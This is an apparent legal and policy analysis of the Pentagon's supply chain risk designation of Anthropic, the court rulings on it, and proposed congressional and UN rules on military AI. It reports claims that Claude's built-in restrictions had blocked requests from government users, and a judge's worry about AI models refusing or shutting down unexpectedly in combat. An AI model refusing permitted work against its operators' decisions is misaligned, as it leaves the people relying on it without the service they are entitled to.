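Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, adds extracting data and manipulating a product in other ways to its definition of the risk, and refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary".

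Challenges to decisions under the 2018 law go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington, while those under the 2010 law start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. Its California case also covered President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. The Washington case covered only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

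The department could have avoided both laws. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the department chose a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Trump and Hegseth supplied much of the evidence. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum justifying the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

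The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying so publicly. Lin did not accept this. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which officials cleared the company for classified work and praised Claude. Nobody in the government had called it a supply chain risk before newspapers reported the dispute.

Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer, and weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's need to get its work done. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a ban on all federal business and a boycott by private companies go far beyond ending a contract. She thought Anthropic would have won under it too. But a lab would have a harder case if the department had only cancelled its contract.

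Lin also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the sanctions took effect. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. This fear rested on a misunderstanding, so a response might have changed the outcome. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude.

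Finally, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the 2010 law, which concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The department had also skipped steps. It had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered, but Hegseth did not discuss any in his letters to congressional committees. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

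In her ruling, Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and she let agencies end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if Anthropic may decline, the department can remove the uncertainty by buying from someone else, which Lin allowed. The government's better argument was that Claude might return inside another contractor's product. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seem able to handle subcontractors.

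### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

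Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that AI models are generally opaque. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, relied more on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

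On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk covered by the 2018 law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) describes the facts behind that conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

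Katsas was most concerned that an AI model could fail in combat. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance that risk against others.

Anthropic's replacements present the same danger. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and OpenAI's filters can also refuse requests. Under Katsas's reasoning, the department could probably exclude OpenAI too if the two had a serious dispute.

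The panel also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On the free speech claim, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

Lin and Katsas explained the same week's events differently, and each explanation has a weakness. In his ultimatum of 24 February, Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, which weakens Lin's explanation because it suggests that the contract mattered more than the criticism. The government's explanation does not fit the scale of the sanctions, since a department that only wanted to protect its own systems had no need to forbid contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. But Katsas did not have to defend those wider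 sanctions, which were not part of the case before him. Officials may have excluded Claude from military systems because of the contract term and added the other sanctions to make an example of the company.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). She said the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that enforces its own terms openly. Her reading would protect almost any lab that refused in public. The majority treats an open refusal and an unpredictable product as enough for the law to apply, which leaves very few labs protected because every frontier lab's product is unpredictable.

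### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic warned in the petition that other American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

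Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents. One likely example is an 18 August decision about Hesai, a Chinese technology company the Pentagon labelled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have let Hesai respond first, because it had shown no particular need for urgency. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court accepted that Hegseth could exclude an American company immediately on urgent grounds.

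The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. This record gives the prediction some support, but it does not show how many similar requests the court turned down, and appeals courts grant few of them. Winning would restore Anthropic's right to compete for military work but not the work itself, which the department has already given to other labs.

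### What a lab that refuses can now expect

The table shows how each measure against Anthropic had fared by late November.

| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to every federal agency | No specific procurement law | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Lin struck it down |
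| Exclusion from national security systems | The 2010 law | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion from the department's systems and contractors' work on them | The 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; rehearing requested |
| A decision to buy from someone else | Ordinary procurement powers | No court prevented it |

A lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms should therefore expect to lose its military work, including subcontracts from other companies. If Lin's ruling survives, the lab can expect to keep its civilian government customers and its commercial dealings with military contractors. Keeping this business would make the result of refusing alone closer to −2 than to −10 in the earlier example of two labs and one contract. But the ruling may not survive, and ABC News expected the government to fight it (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

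Even a lab that wins in court will suffer some damage first. Anthropic waited 27 days for Lin's first order, and meanwhile defence contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, to a rival's model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and could survive this while paying for two lawsuits, but a smaller supplier such as Reflection AI might have to give in before a judge ruled.

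A lab will do better if it has something the government badly wants. According to April press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, even though the agency's parent department had just called the company a risk to national security.

The rulings also affect how a lab should refuse. Lin's findings on speech depended on Anthropic's public criticism, so a lab that refused quietly would have less evidence that officials were retaliating against its views, though officials would also have less reason to retaliate. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning leaves a lab exposed whether it refuses publicly or quietly, because it rests on the refusal itself.

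Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. The rule would have changed little for Anthropic, which could not alter a model in operation anyway. It could matter a great deal to OpenAI, which says its red lines hold because it can update its filters and switch off the service. If the memorandum covers those steps, OpenAI would need the government's approval before using them to enforce its limits on the government.

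### Terms that every supplier must accept

A rule that applied to all suppliers would remove the main obstacle to a shared limit, because no lab could win business by offering looser terms. Federal procurement rules are moving towards uniform terms, but ones that allow no supplier limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause already sets such terms for the department's AI contracts, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes draft rules that would make the government's rights irrevocable.

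If those rules take effect, a lab will have to accept the standard terms or not bid, with no option to negotiate a limit. This would end competition over who offers the fewest restrictions, since every bidder would offer none. If the rules also covered civilian agencies, a lab that refused the terms because it objected only to two military uses would lose its other government customers too.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed banning retaliation against companies that limit the use of their technology. Such a ban would make the protections from Lin's ruling more secure, because a company would not have to prove that officials were punishing its speech. To change the result in Washington, the ban would also have to establish that an open disagreement about contract terms is not a supply chain risk.

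Even with a ban on retaliation, the department could buy from a rival the same day, as it did in February, and the use the lab had forbidden would go ahead on the rival's model. The ban would help more if several labs each wanted to refuse but feared the sanctions.

### The Senate committee's rules

The other approach is to restrict the military directly. The Senate Armed Services Committee did this in the draft of the annual defence bill it completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. As recently as April, Congress had seemed far from passing any limits on military AI.

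The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, the phrase already in Directive 3000.09. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The committee tried to supply some content by requiring that these systems:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
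- give operators adequate data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records of target selection could help investigators after a disaster such as the strike on the school in Minab.

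The rules would not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's red line is still stricter. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. But if the rules became law, the department could no longer rewrite them by itself, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

The draft is weaker on enforcement. It assigns the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

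The draft's one outright ban would stop anyone from using AI or autonomous systems for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought this in 2023. The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. It would barely restrict the military, because no official in this dispute has asked for an AI that can start a nuclear war.

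The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other proposals from Democratic senators are. This is unfortunate, because the larger gap in existing law is on surveillance.

### The House text of December

A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers agree on a bill and the president signs it. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules in the final version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on 8 December. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which suggests that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on the text.

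The opening titles of the House text, on procurement and research, have headings on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and deputy directors for operational testing. None mentions human judgment, nuclear launch or domestic surveillance. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate committee's rules on those subjects, because Congress could have put them in a later title.

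### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

An American statute would not bind China or Russia, so the Pentagon's argument from competition applies to laws as much as to company limits. An international agreement could address that argument. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

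Experts have two years to produce a text, so no agreement is likely before late 2028. Governments have not decided whether the agreement will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern weapons, so even a strong treaty would not address what a government does with data on its own population.

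Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are only for military, defence or national security use. A European lab that wanted to refuse a military use would also have to rely on its contract rather than on the law.

### Whether laws would make company limits unnecessary

If Congress passed adequate rules, the labs would have much less reason to set their own limits, which Amodei presented as temporary. The Pentagon could not avoid a statute by changing suppliers, because the law would apply to xAI as well as Anthropic, and to open-weight models, which no supplier can restrict.

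Every lab that signed one of the 2026 contracts agreed to "lawful" use. That clause makes the labs' own limits weak today, but it also means that if Congress made a use unlawful, all of those contracts would exclude it at once. Nobody would have to renegotiate, and no lab would have to trust its rivals or risk a case under competition law.

That benefit depends on how much Congress forbids. The Senate committee's text would make autonomous weapons safer and easier to investigate, but a weapon that passed testing could still attack without a human decision. A lab that shares Amodei's view that current models are too unreliable for this would still have a reason to refuse. It would have less reason if the testing office had enough money and staff to find the faults that worry him.

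The case for keeping a company limit is stronger for surveillance, where the committee's text is vaguest. Anthropic's surveillance limit would become redundant only if Congress restricted the bulk analysis of purchased records or required a warrant for it.

The timing also supports the sceptics. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025 and had agreements on those terms with seven companies by May 2026. The Senate committee finished its draft a month later, and the House text appeared in December. For most of that year, the military was using AI models in a war under rules that predated them. A company can refuse in a day, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic's refusal limited only the use of its own model.

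Company limits and laws would work best together if the labs' limits lasted until Congress replaced them. Instead, the government is already using its standard clause to remove limits from new contracts, while the proposed rules on weapons are unfinished and those on surveillance are even weaker.
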